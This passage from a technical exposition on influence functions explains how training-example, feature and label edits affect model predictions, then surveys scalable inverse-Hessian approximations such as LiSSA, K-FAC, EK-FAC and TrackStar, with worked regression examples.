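The copy was never in the training set, but the formula needs only its gradient at the trained parameters, which one can compute for any input and label. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) relies on the same fact to estimate the effect of a label edit on decision trees, by simulating the removal of the old example and the addition of the new one.

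### Words and other discrete inputs

This derivation doesn't require the edit to be small. That matters for text, because a word like "verify" can't be added to or removed from an email gradually. Koh and Liang point out that the weights of the two versions of the email can still change smoothly. Halfway through the replacement, the versions with and without "verify" each have half the original email's weight. The same approach works for changing a label from spam to legitimate.

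"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" states that the approximation "holds for arbitrary $\delta$", which is true only in a limited sense. The formula uses the exact gradients of both versions of the example, however different they are, but it still extrapolates linearly from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = 1/n$. It also keeps the Hessian of the original data, although replacing the example removes the original's contribution to the Hessian and adds that of the changed copy.

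If the edit adds a word that occurs in no other training email, the loss before the edit is flat in the direction of that word's weight, apart from any regularisation. The inverse Hessian is therefore large in that direction, and the formula can predict a very large shift. The curvature added by the edited email would limit the actual shift.

For squared error in a linear model, one can repair this by using the Hessian of the edited data, as in the Newton step for removal:

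$$\hat\theta_{z\to z_\delta} - \hat\theta = -\frac{1}{n}\Big[H + \tfrac{1}{n}\big(\nabla^2_\theta L(z_\delta) - \nabla^2_\theta L(z)\big)\Big]^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

Like that step, this is exact for least squares but needs a new inverse for every edit.

### Small changes and the influence of a feature

If the features are continuous and the edit is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately a matrix times $\delta$:

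$$\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) \approx \big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta.$$

The matrix has one row per parameter and one column per feature. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the example's loss gradient changes as one feature increases. Substituting this into the estimated shift and applying the chain rule gives the effect on a test loss:

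$$\nabla_\delta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{z\to z_\delta})^{\top}\Big|_{\delta=0} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The result is a list of feature influences, one number per feature of the training example. For an image, there is one number per pixel, and the numbers can be drawn as a heatmap. Koh and Liang define this quantity in equation 5 without the factor $1/n$, but include the factor in section 3, where they explain how to compute the result. Leaving it out doesn't affect comparisons between features, but it makes the numbers $n$ times too large as estimates of what retraining would do.

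The estimated effect of removing an example is an extrapolation, and it can be badly wrong when the example has high leverage. Feature influence has no such error, because it is the exact derivative of the retrained model with respect to the feature. One can check this by differentiating the first-order condition $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$ with respect to $x$, which gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx} + \frac{1}{n}\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) = 0.$$

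As the edit shrinks to zero, the change in curvature and the leverage correction also vanish. Using the derivative to estimate the effect of a larger edit reintroduces the error.

### The regression with three points again

The regression from the previous section had training inputs A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), fitted weights $\hat\theta = (2/3,\ 5/3)$, and a residual of $r = 1/3$ on A. In a linear model with squared error, $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L = x\theta^{\top} - rI$. The influence of feature $k$ on the prediction at $x_{\text{test}}$ is therefore

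$$\frac{\partial\hat y_{\text{test}}}{\partial x_k} = r\,a_k - \theta_k\,(a^{\top}x), \qquad a = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}x_{\text{test}}.$$

There are two terms because editing a feature changes which weights the example's gradient acts on, and also changes the model's prediction for the example and therefore the residual.

For a test input of (1, 0), the vector $a$ is $(2/3,\,-1/3)$, and its product with A's input is 2/3. The influences of A's two features are

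$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 - \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 = -\tfrac29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13\cdot\big(-\tfrac13\big) - \tfrac53\cdot\tfrac23 = -\tfrac{11}{9}.$$

The second feature has five and a half times the influence of the first, although its value in A is zero. Nearly all of its influence comes from the residual. Raising A's second feature from 0 to 0.1 raises the model's prediction for A by 1/6, which halves the gap to A's label. Because the prediction was too low, training on A pushed the first weight up, and the smaller gap weakens that push.

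The small-change estimate multiplies the feature influence by the size of the edit, while the replacement estimate uses the gradients of both versions of A. Retraining shows how accurate each estimate is.

| Edit to A | Small-change estimate | Replacement estimate | Actual change in prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature from 1 to 1.1 | −0.022 | −0.027 | −0.023 |
| First feature from 1 to 0 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.67 |
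| Second feature from 0 to 1 | −1.22 | −0.67 | −1.17 |

In the second row, the small-change estimate has the wrong sign. If A's first feature has the value $u$, the retrained model predicts $2u/(2u^2+1)$ at (1, 0). Lowering $u$ from 1 raises this prediction slightly until about $u = 0.71$. The prediction then falls to zero at $u = 0$, where A's input is (0, 0) and has no effect on either weight. Setting the feature to zero is therefore equivalent to deleting A. The replacement estimate has the right sign but is too small by a factor of three, as was the estimate for removing A.

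In the third row, the small-change estimate is more accurate than the replacement estimate, which misses much of the change because it ignores the curvature that the new input adds. The formula with the updated Hessian gives the actual change in all three rows.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Judged by the derivatives, the feature of A that mattered more to the prediction at (1, 0) is the second, whose value is zero. That can be a sensible answer, since adding the word "invoice" to a training email that lacks it might change the filter a great deal. But it seems wrong to explain the filter's behaviour by a word that the email doesn't contain.

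Feature influence measures sensitivity, the rate at which the prediction would change if the feature changed. Contribution is the part of the prediction that depends on the feature having its present value instead of zero, and a common estimate is the gradient times the value. For A this gives $-2/9 \times 1 = -2/9$ for the first feature and $-11/9 \times 0 = 0$ for the second, so the first feature has the larger estimated contribution in magnitude, although the second has the larger sensitivity.

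Gradient times value is again a straight-line estimate. By this estimate, the first feature's value of 1 lowers the prediction by 2/9 compared with a value of 0, but the table shows that it raises the prediction by 2/3. For a single word in an email, computing the replacement estimate with the word removed is safer, since this at least uses the real gradient of the edited email.

Changing an input's units from metres to centimetres makes the derivative with respect to it a hundred times smaller but leaves gradient times value unchanged. However, gradient times value assumes that zero means "absent". This is reasonable for a word count, but a pixel value of zero usually means black, and after standardisation a value of zero means average.

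As a practical example, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission from 127 features. Only four patients in the training data were children, and three of them had been readmitted. The model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, and feature influence showed that the variable marking a patient as a child accounted for much of this. The derivative and the gradient times value are equal for this variable because it is coded as 1 for the four children. They would differ for a diagnosis that none of the four had, because its value would be 0.

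Feature influence can also show that a model depends on details no person would notice. Koh and Liang took an image classifier with only its top layer trained and tried to flip its correct predictions on 591 test images, one at a time. For 57% of them, imperceptible changes to a single training image were enough. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) have since studied similar edits in *Infusion*. According to Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, those edits changed behaviour reliably only in vision models.

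### Label sensitivity is influence without the residual

Labels can change too. Koh and Liang mention that analogous equations apply to them but do not write them out. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, do, by putting $\nabla_y\nabla_\theta L$ in the place of $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$. Geertsema and Geertsema collect the resulting derivatives in a matrix they call the target-response Jacobian:

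$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_j}.$$

Each entry is the rate at which prediction $i$ changes as the label of training example $j$ increases and the model is retrained. If $i$ and $j$ are the same training example in a least-squares regression, the entry is that example's leverage. Statisticians extended leverage to other models in the 1990s, but only for predictions at the training inputs.

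The label sensitivity $J_{ij}$ is closely related to the influence of the example. Let $f_j$ be the model's output for training example $j$ and $r_j = y_j - f_j$ its residual, with a loss of $\tfrac12(y_j - f_j)^2$. The loss gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_j = -\,r_j\,\nabla_\theta f_j.$$

Raising the label by one unit while holding the parameters fixed changes this gradient by

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y_j}\nabla_\theta L_j = -\nabla_\theta f_j.$$

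So the loss gradient is the residual times the gradient's label derivative. To get the effect on a prediction, one multiplies either vector by the same factors, $-\tfrac1n H^{-1}$ and the gradient of the prediction. The vector $-\nabla_\theta f_j$ gives the label sensitivity, and $\nabla_\theta L_j$ gives the influence. Therefore

$$\mathcal I_{ij} = J_{ij}\,r_j.$$

Here $\mathcal I_{ij}$ is the derivative of prediction $i$ with respect to a weight that multiplies example $j$'s loss and normally equals 1. Koh and Liang's version is $n$ times larger because they add weight outside the average.

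For A and the prediction at (1, 0), the label sensitivity is 2/3 and the residual is 1/3. Their product is 2/9, the same slope we found in the previous section by changing A's weight directly.

In least squares, predictions are linear in the labels, so $J$ is exact for changes of any size. Lowering A's label from 1 to 0 lowers the prediction by 2/3, to 0, just as deleting A does. The two match because a model trained only on B and C predicts 0 for A, so adding A with that label adds no loss at that solution and leaves the minimum where it is. Deleting an example from a least-squares regression therefore has the same effect as changing its label to the prediction of a model trained without it. The influence estimate of deletion corresponds to a smaller change, which moves the label only to the current prediction of 2/3.

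Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, describe the same structure in Bayesian terms. Their exact formula for removing an example from a linear regression multiplies the model's error on the example by the variance of the prediction when the example is left out. For A, the variance is 2 (in units of the noise variance) and the error is 1/3, so the product is again 2/3. They derive similar products for a wide range of training algorithms. Label sensitivity contains only the variance factor.

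The identity also holds for logistic regression and for networks trained with logistic loss, if labels are 0 or 1 and the residual is the label minus the predicted probability. The spam email from the previous section that the filter rates 99% likely to be spam has a residual of only 0.01. Changing its label to legitimate changes the label by 1, so the estimated effect on a test email's spam score is a hundred times larger than the effect of removing the email. Changing an email's label could therefore have a large effect even if the email is near the bottom of an influence ranking.

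### What goes wrong if influence stands in for label sensitivity

Some methods use influence to choose which labels to change. Geertsema and Geertsema cite a 2023 method by Richardson and colleagues that ranks training examples by their influence on a measure of fairness, then flips the labels of the highest-ranked ones. Geertsema and Geertsema use the identity to predict three ways in which influence fails as an estimate of the effect of changing a label.

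They call the first one "interpolation collapse". As a model fits its training data more closely, the residuals shrink towards zero and so do the influence scores, but the label sensitivities can stay large. If a model passes exactly through its training points, every influence score is zero, yet changing any label would still change the model's predictions.

Even if the residuals are large, they usually have mixed signs. An example whose label is above the model's prediction has a positive residual, and one whose label is below it has a negative residual. Multiplying by the residual then reverses the predicted direction for about half the examples, which Geertsema and Geertsema call direction washout. For random changes to single labels that are equally likely to go up or down, the correlation between the effects predicted by influence and by $J$ is

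$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals, with more weight on examples whose labels matter more to the prediction. If the residuals average close to zero, so does the correlation.

True-class collapse affects classifiers with several classes. A training image labelled 7 has a separate sensitivity for each of the ten digits, because relabelling it as a 1 has a different effect from relabelling it as a 4. Influence combines these sensitivities into one number per prediction, in which only the image's recorded class has a positive weight. Influence therefore predicts the same effect for every new label. The number also shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the recorded class.

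To test these predictions, Geertsema and Geertsema trained small networks with one hidden layer, changed one training label at a time, and refitted the network after each change. They scored the estimates by an $R^2$ for each prediction. A score of 1 means the estimates match the refits exactly, and always predicting the average shift scores 0. The score can be written as

$$R^2 = 2\rho\alpha - \alpha^2 - \beta^2,$$

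where $\rho$ is the correlation between estimated and actual shifts, $\alpha$ is the ratio of their standard deviations, and $\beta$ is a standardised difference between their means. Unlike a rank correlation, this penalises estimates that have the right order but the wrong size.

| Data set | Training examples | $R^2$ of label sensitivity | $R^2$ of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 (simulated regression) | 2,000 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
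| MAGIC (telescope events) | 14,265 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 1,000,000 | 0.99 | −0.21 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,000 | 0.92 | −0.20 |

On the first three data sets, the correlation between influence and the actual shifts was close to zero, as direction washout predicts. On MNIST, the predicted shifts were only a tenth as large as they should have been.

The negative scores are not evidence against influence functions. The test measures how predictions change when labels change, while influence functions were built to estimate how predictions change when examples are given more or less weight. Geertsema and Geertsema say this themselves. With squared error, the comparison also mixes units. If the labels are house prices in dollars, multiplying a label change by an influence score gives an answer in squared dollars, so its size depends on whether one measures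 prices in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

The high scores for $J$ are more informative because they show that a derivative can predict the result of refitting a neural network. But the conditions were favourable. The networks were small, smooth and regularised, training continued until the gradient was almost zero, and every refit started from the original parameters, which kept it near the same minimum. The changes were also moderate. On the three classification tasks, no label moved by more than 0.3 of the distance between two classes, so the result does not directly cover flipping a label. The calculation also used the exact Hessian, and replacing it with a common approximation lowered the MNIST score from 0.92 to 0.74.

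A further experiment changed many labels at once. A data set of Californian house prices records every value above \$500,000 as \$500,001, which affects 965 of its 20,640 districts. Geertsema and Geertsema asked how a network's predictions would change if those capped values had been 5% to 50% higher. Across the held-out districts, label sensitivity predicted the changes with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00, compared with at most 0.27 for influence. Influence multiplies each price increase by the district's residual, so it predicts almost no effect from a capped district that the model already fits well, however much its price rises.

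### Finding labels to correct and responses to rewrite

Derivatives with respect to labels help find annotation errors because they estimate the effect of correcting a label instead of discarding the example. Adebayo and colleagues use them to look for label errors that make a model worse for a particular demographic group. They estimate how changing a label would affect a measure computed within that group, such as calibration error, the mismatch between the model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. In tests with artificially flipped labels, they report that this method was 10–40% better than methods based only on the model's loss at identifying training inputs that improve such a measure. This matters most for the smallest groups, whose calibration could change substantially when even 5% of the training labels were flipped.

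*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) uses the replacement formula instead. It estimates how relabelling a training example would change one predicted probability, using the difference between the example's loss gradients under the new and old labels. It then works through the examples, starting with the most influential, to find a small set of labels on which the prediction depends.

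In a language model, the label corresponds to the text that the model learns to produce. Luo and colleagues compared changing the weight of training examples with rewriting them, using four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied whether the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses while keeping the instructions.

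Deleting and doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Replacing them with refusals made the models decline more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those Luo and colleagues got by rewriting randomly chosen examples.

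The residual identity suggests a reason for the difference. If the model already assigns the original response a high probability, the loss gradient is small and extra weight adds little, while a new response with a low probability produces a large gradient. Luo and colleagues stress that the influence scores do not predict the size of the rewriting effect, since they come from the original responses, but the scores were still useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. A score that includes the residual can therefore pick better examples to change than chance, even if it poorly estimates the effect of changing their labels.

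### Unlearning features and labels

The replacement formula can also update a model directly. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, use it for machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of some training data without retraining. A person's name or phone number may occur in hundreds of emails, and deleting all of them would throw away much else. Warnecke and colleagues instead define a corrected version $\tilde z$ of each affected example $z$ and shift the parameters by

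$$-H^{-1}\Big(\sum\nabla_\theta L(\tilde z,\hat\theta) - \sum\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\Big).$$

There is no $1/n$ factor because they sum the training loss instead of averaging it. To remove a feature altogether, they set it to zero in every example, compute the update, and then delete the matching input from the model. If a model begins with a linear transformation of the input, training it with the feature set to zero is equivalent to training it without the feature.

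With strongly convex losses, such as regularised logistic regression, adding a suitable amount of noise in training provably makes the updated model almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. The proven bound on the error grows with the square of the number of affected examples, so the method suits limited corrections.

Neural networks have no such guarantee. Warnecke and colleagues trained a text generator with 3.3 million parameters on *Alice in Wonderland*, after inserting many copies of a sentence with a made-up telephone number. The model memorised the number, but after the update it was no more likely to produce that number than other digit strings. The update was 28 times faster than retraining, while continued training on the corrected text often left the number recoverable. The researchers also flipped the labels of some training images. The update nearly restored the original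 accuracy after 2,500 flips but could not repair the damage from 10,000.

These results provide little evidence about how accurate the influence formula is in networks, because an update without the inverse Hessian removed the telephone number equally well. This update, which Warnecke and colleagues also tried, moves the parameters along the difference of the two gradients, with a step size chosen by hand. They judged it the better compromise in both experiments because it was faster.

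Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, used feature influence to choose changes to the pixels of training images that should make a short round of further training imitate the deletion of other images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the resulting model was further from one retrained without the deleted images than the models produced by two existing unlearning methods were, in all three runs. Pixel edits can move the parameters only in certain directions, which may not include the one that deletion requires.

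Wu and colleagues also found two errors in the published code for the perturbation method, which its developers designed to improve ordinary training. The code computed each direction on a cropped, flipped and rescaled version of an image but applied it to the raw image, where the same entry can refer to a different pixel in different units. The code also changed labels by such small amounts that rounding removed all of the changes. Wu and colleagues corrected the image directions before running the CIFAR-10 comparison, so the first error does not explain the failure.

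## Computing influence when the Hessian is too large to invert

Computing the influence of an example, a feature or a label always involves the inverse Hessian. For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, forming the Hessian takes about $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes about $p^3$. Koh and Liang's digit classifier has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries, and a laptop can invert it. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian would take up 4 terabytes in single precision, and inverting it would take about $10^{18}$ operations.

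But an influence score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and a single vector, and one can compute that product without writing out the matrix.

### One solve per test example

The estimated effect of removing training example $z_i$ is $\frac1n\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$. Multiplying from the right would mean solving a system of equations for every training example. Because $H$ is symmetric, one can instead solve once for the test example,

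$$s = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta),$$

and then take the dot product $\frac1n\,s\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ for each training example. With 55,000 training images, this replaces 55,000 solves with one.

In the regression with three points, the observable was the prediction at (1, 0), whose gradient is (1, 0). Solving for $s$ gives $(2,-1)$. Its dot products with the gradients of A, B and C are −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and dividing by $n = 3$ gives estimated changes of −2/9, 1/9 and 1/9.

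The same $s$ also gives the feature influences:

$$-\frac1n\,\nabla_x\big(s\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)\big).$$

For a network, the matrix $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ is too large to build, but $s\cdot\nabla_\theta L$ is a single number. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, can differentiate this number with respect to all the input features at once while holding $s$ fixed. For A, this gives −2/9 and −11/9, the same values found earlier. Once $s$ is known, computing a heatmap for a training image takes only one more derivative.

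### Hessian-vector products

To find $s$ without the matrix, one needs a way to multiply $H$ by a vector $v$. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\hat\theta + tv)\bigg|_{t=0} = \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla R(\hat\theta)\cdot v\big).$$

We can evaluate the last expression by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with the fixed vector $v$ to get one number, and differentiating that number with respect to the parameters. Koh and Liang use an algorithm that Pearlmutter published in 1994, which computes the Hessian-vector product for one example in about the time it takes to compute that example's gradient, typically $O(p)$. The full Hessian is an average over all $n$ examples, so its product with $v$ takes $O(np)$ time.

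In linear regression, the Hessian of the loss on one example is $xx^{\top}$, so its product with a vector $v$ is $x(x\cdot v)$. We can compute this with one dot product and one multiplication of a vector by a number, without forming a matrix with $p^2$ entries.

### Conjugate gradients

The next step is to turn the inversion into a minimisation. The function

$$q(t) = \tfrac12\,t^{\top}Ht - v^{\top}t$$

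has the gradient $Ht - v$, which is zero exactly when $t = H^{-1}v$. The method of conjugate gradients finds this minimum by moving to the lowest point along one direction at a time. It chooses each new direction $d$ so that $d^{\top}Hd' = 0$ for every earlier direction $d'$, which ensures that a new step doesn't undo the progress of previous ones. With exact arithmetic it finishes in at most $p$ steps, and in practice it usually gets close much sooner.

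The regression has two parameters, so two steps suffice. For $v = (1, 0)$ and a start at $(0, 0)$, the method moves to $(1.5,\,0)$ and then to the exact answer, $(2,-1)$.

Each step needs one product with the full Hessian, and therefore a pass over the whole training set. The method also requires positive curvature in every direction, because $q$ has no lowest point if the curvature is negative in some direction.

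*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes this failure in models that process both images and text. The influence calculation covered about 600 million parameters, and the Hessian had strongly negative curvature in some directions. As the number of steps rose from 10 to 40 to 160, the largest influence score rose from 0.19 to 0.35 to 3.31. The top-ten lists of training examples after 10 and 160 steps shared no examples.

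### The stochastic recursion

For large training sets, Koh and Liang found a method from Agarwal and colleagues, often called LiSSA, much faster than conjugate gradients. It rests on a geometric series. For a number $h$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots,$$

and the same holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues (its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions) all lie between 0 and 2. Starting from $u_0 = v$, one can add up the series by repeating

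$$u_j = v + (I - H)\,u_{j-1}.$$

This rearranges to $u_j = u_{j-1} + (v - Hu_{j-1})$, which is a gradient descent step on $q$ with step size 1.

With one parameter and $v = 1$, the recursion should approach $1/h$.

| Step | $h = 0.5$ | $h = 2.5$ | $h = 2.5$, scaled down by 4 | $h = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.344 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.379 | 2.97 |
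| 3 | 1.875 | −1.625 | 0.392 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 3.438 | 0.397 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 1.969 | −4.156 | 0.399 | 5.85 |
| Correct value | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100 |

Each step multiplies the error by $1-h$. The error halves when $h = 0.5$, but when $h = 2.5$ it changes sign and grows by half, so the recursion diverges. The remedy is to divide the Hessian by a constant, run the recursion, and divide the result by the same constant, as in the fourth column.

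The last column shows that the recursion converges slowly when curvature is weak. With $h = 0.01$, it needs 458 steps to come within 1% of the correct value. Scaling the Hessian down to prevent divergence in the directions of strongest curvature slows convergence further in the weak ones, where a training example can move the parameters furthest. In a completely flat direction, the result after $j$ steps is $j+1$ instead of infinity. Stopping early therefore limits the effect of flat directions, much as damping does. A damping constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from exceeding $1/\lambda$ in directions where the curvature is zero or positive.

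Each step of the exact recursion uses the full Hessian. The stochastic version replaces it with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example, which reduces the computation per step from $O(np)$ to $O(p)$. The draws are independent, so the expected value of the estimate follows the exact recursion.

Individual runs can still diverge, so Koh and Liang impose the stricter condition that no single example's scaled Hessian may have an eigenvalue above 1. Suppose nine of ten training examples have a curvature of 0 and the tenth has a curvature of 5. The average is 0.5, so the exact recursion converges to 2. But sampling the tenth example multiplies the current error by −4, and the variance of the estimate grows without limit. When no bound on the curvature is known, Koh and Liang tune the scale by trial and error until the recursion converges.

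To reduce the remaining noise, they repeat the $t$-step procedure $r$ times and average the results. On MNIST they used $r = 10$ and $t = 5{,}000$, which takes 50,000 single-example products, fewer than the 55,000 in one step of conjugate gradients. The estimates still matched retraining closely. Even a single run identified the most influential images, though with more noise. Scoring every training example this way takes $O(np + rtp)$ time.

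### Kronecker factors: K-FAC and EK-FAC

Conjugate gradients and the recursion have to be rerun for every test example, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* notes that the recursion often needs thousands of steps. For large models, researchers instead fit an easily inverted approximation of the Hessian once and reuse it for every test example. The most common choice is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies the Hessian in several stages.

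It begins by replacing $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_i^{\top}\,H_i^{\text{out}}\,J_i,$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and $H_i^{\text{out}}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. This keeps the curvature of the loss and discards the curvature of the network itself. For logistic regression nothing is lost, because the output is linear in the weights. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so adding a damping term $\lambda I$ makes it invertible.

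K-FAC then ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. The gradient of the weight matrix is $\delta a^{\top}$, and the layer's block is an average that K-FAC splits in two:

$$\mathbb E\big[aa^{\top}\otimes\delta\delta^{\top}\big] \approx \mathbb E\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\big] = A\otimes S.$$

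This formula uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the recorded ones. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. If the vector to be multiplied is reshaped into a matrix $V$ with the same shape as the layer's weights, multiplying by the inverse gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$, so one only has to invert the two small matrices $A$ and $S$.

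*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) states that storage for a layer with $i$ inputs and $o$ outputs falls from $O(i^2o^2)$ to $O(i^2+o^2)$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing two million numbers instead of a trillion.

Splitting the average discards any correlation between the sizes of the input and the gradient on the same example. Suppose a layer has one weight, and $a$ and $\delta$ are both 2 on half the training examples and both 0 on the rest. The average of $a^2\delta^2$ is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages, 2 and 2, and gets 4. It underestimates the curvature by half and so doubles the inverse.

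EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) fixes this error. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ and measures the curvature along each one as the mean squared gradient in that direction. In the one-weight example, this gives 8. The measurement requires another pass over the training data, and EK-FAC still discards any curvature that couples two of these directions. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), EK-FAC is also limited to linear and convolutional layers, so it leaves out others such as normalisation layers.

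*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* argues that for large models EK-FAC has a much smaller error than the recursion. The paper's proof assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exact, which they generally are not. Running more steps reduces the recursion's error, but EK-FAC's error stays fixed after fitting.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) presents ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to rescale each direction before running the recursion. If the true curvature in a direction is 0.01 and EK-FAC estimates 0.0125, the rescaled curvature is 0.8. Each step then removes 80% of the error in that direction instead of 1%.

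### Projected gradients: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Even with a good approximation to $H^{-1}$, the dot products take a lot of computation, because every new test example needs the gradients of all the training examples again. Storing the gradients avoids recomputing them but takes a great deal of space. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) estimate that one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes in half precision. At that size, the gradients for a million training examples would take 16 petabytes.

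Projection methods store a short summary of each gradient $g$, its product with a matrix $\Phi$ that has $k$ rows, where $k$ is much smaller than $p$. If the entries of $\Phi$ are random and suitably scaled, dot products between the summaries approximately equal those between the full gradients. With $k = 10{,}000$, the typical error in the cosine between two gradients is about 0.01. This error is small compared with the cosine between closely related examples, but it can hide the weak similarities between most pairs.

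TRAK uses such random projections. In a large model, the projection matrix $\Phi$ would be too big to store, so LoGra and TrackStar project each layer's gradient matrix from both sides, which requires only two small matrices per layer. LoGra can also choose the projection directions from the data instead of at random.

The Hessian is easier to compute and invert in the projected space, where it has only $k^2$ entries, or fewer if one treats the layers separately. These methods discard everything outside the $k$ directions, including the effect that curvature in the other directions would have had on the scores.

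TrackStar estimates the curvature as the average of $\hat g\hat g^{\top}$ over the projected gradients $\hat g$. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, it uses the recorded labels, which gives the "empirical Fisher" rather than the Gauss–Newton matrix. The difference matters most for surprising labels. In logistic regression, an example's curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of its label. The empirical Fisher replaces this factor with $(1-p)^2$. For the mislabelled email whose label had a probability of 5%, the factor rises from 0.0475 to 0.9025, so the empirical Fisher overstates the email's curvature 19-fold, which lowers its estimated influence.

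TrackStar also mixes in curvature from the test examples' gradients to reduce the weight of directions they all share. It then scales every gradient to the same length.

Heo and colleagues prove that, when the future test examples are unknown, the best $k$ numbers to store for a training gradient, by their measure of worst-case error, are its coordinates along the main directions of variation among the training gradients after multiplication by $H^{-1/2}$. Their method approximates these directions with EK-FAC and stores only the sign of each number, plus one scale per layer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes.

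Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recommend storing training gradients for reuse when there are many test examples. For a few known test examples, their open-source data attribution library, *Bergson*, can compute each training gradient, score it and discard it without needing to compress it.

### Gradient similarity

The approximation that needs the least computation sets $H$ to the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the two loss gradients, or their cosine similarity. This score still depends on the labels and on how similarly the model represents the two examples, but it ignores how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other training examples.

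In the three-point regression, gradient similarity gives A, B and C scores of −1/3, 0 and 1/3 for the prediction at (1, 0). B gets zero because its only nonzero feature is the second one, and this prediction uses only the first weight. Yet retraining without B raises the prediction by 1/3, as much as retraining without C. The full influence formula gives B and C equal scores because it includes the curvature that links the two weights.

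*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) leaves out the Hessian because estimates of its inverse can be unstable, and compares gradients by their cosine so that examples with large gradients don't dominate. But in logistic regression, scaling the gradient to length 1 also removes the size of the training error. A spam email that the model classifies as spam with 99% confidence then counts as much as the same email would at 60%.

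More elaborate methods can be almost equivalent to gradient similarity. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* tried an empirical Fisher built from 32 training gradients in a space of 600 million dimensions. Multiplying a test gradient by the damped inverse barely changed its direction (cosine 0.987). The usual numerical checks looked excellent, but rankings based on different samples of 32 examples had a correlation of 0.993 because the damping term determined nearly all of the inverse.

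The table compares the costs for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, assuming that TrackStar keeps 1,024 numbers per gradient.

| Method | Numbers stored for curvature | Passes over the data to fit curvature | Numbers per training gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | 2 million | 1 | 1 million |
| EK-FAC | 3 million | 2 | 1 million |
| TrackStar | 1 million | 1 | 1,024 |
| Gradient similarity | none | none | 1 million, or 1,024 if projected |

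### Which approximation matters most

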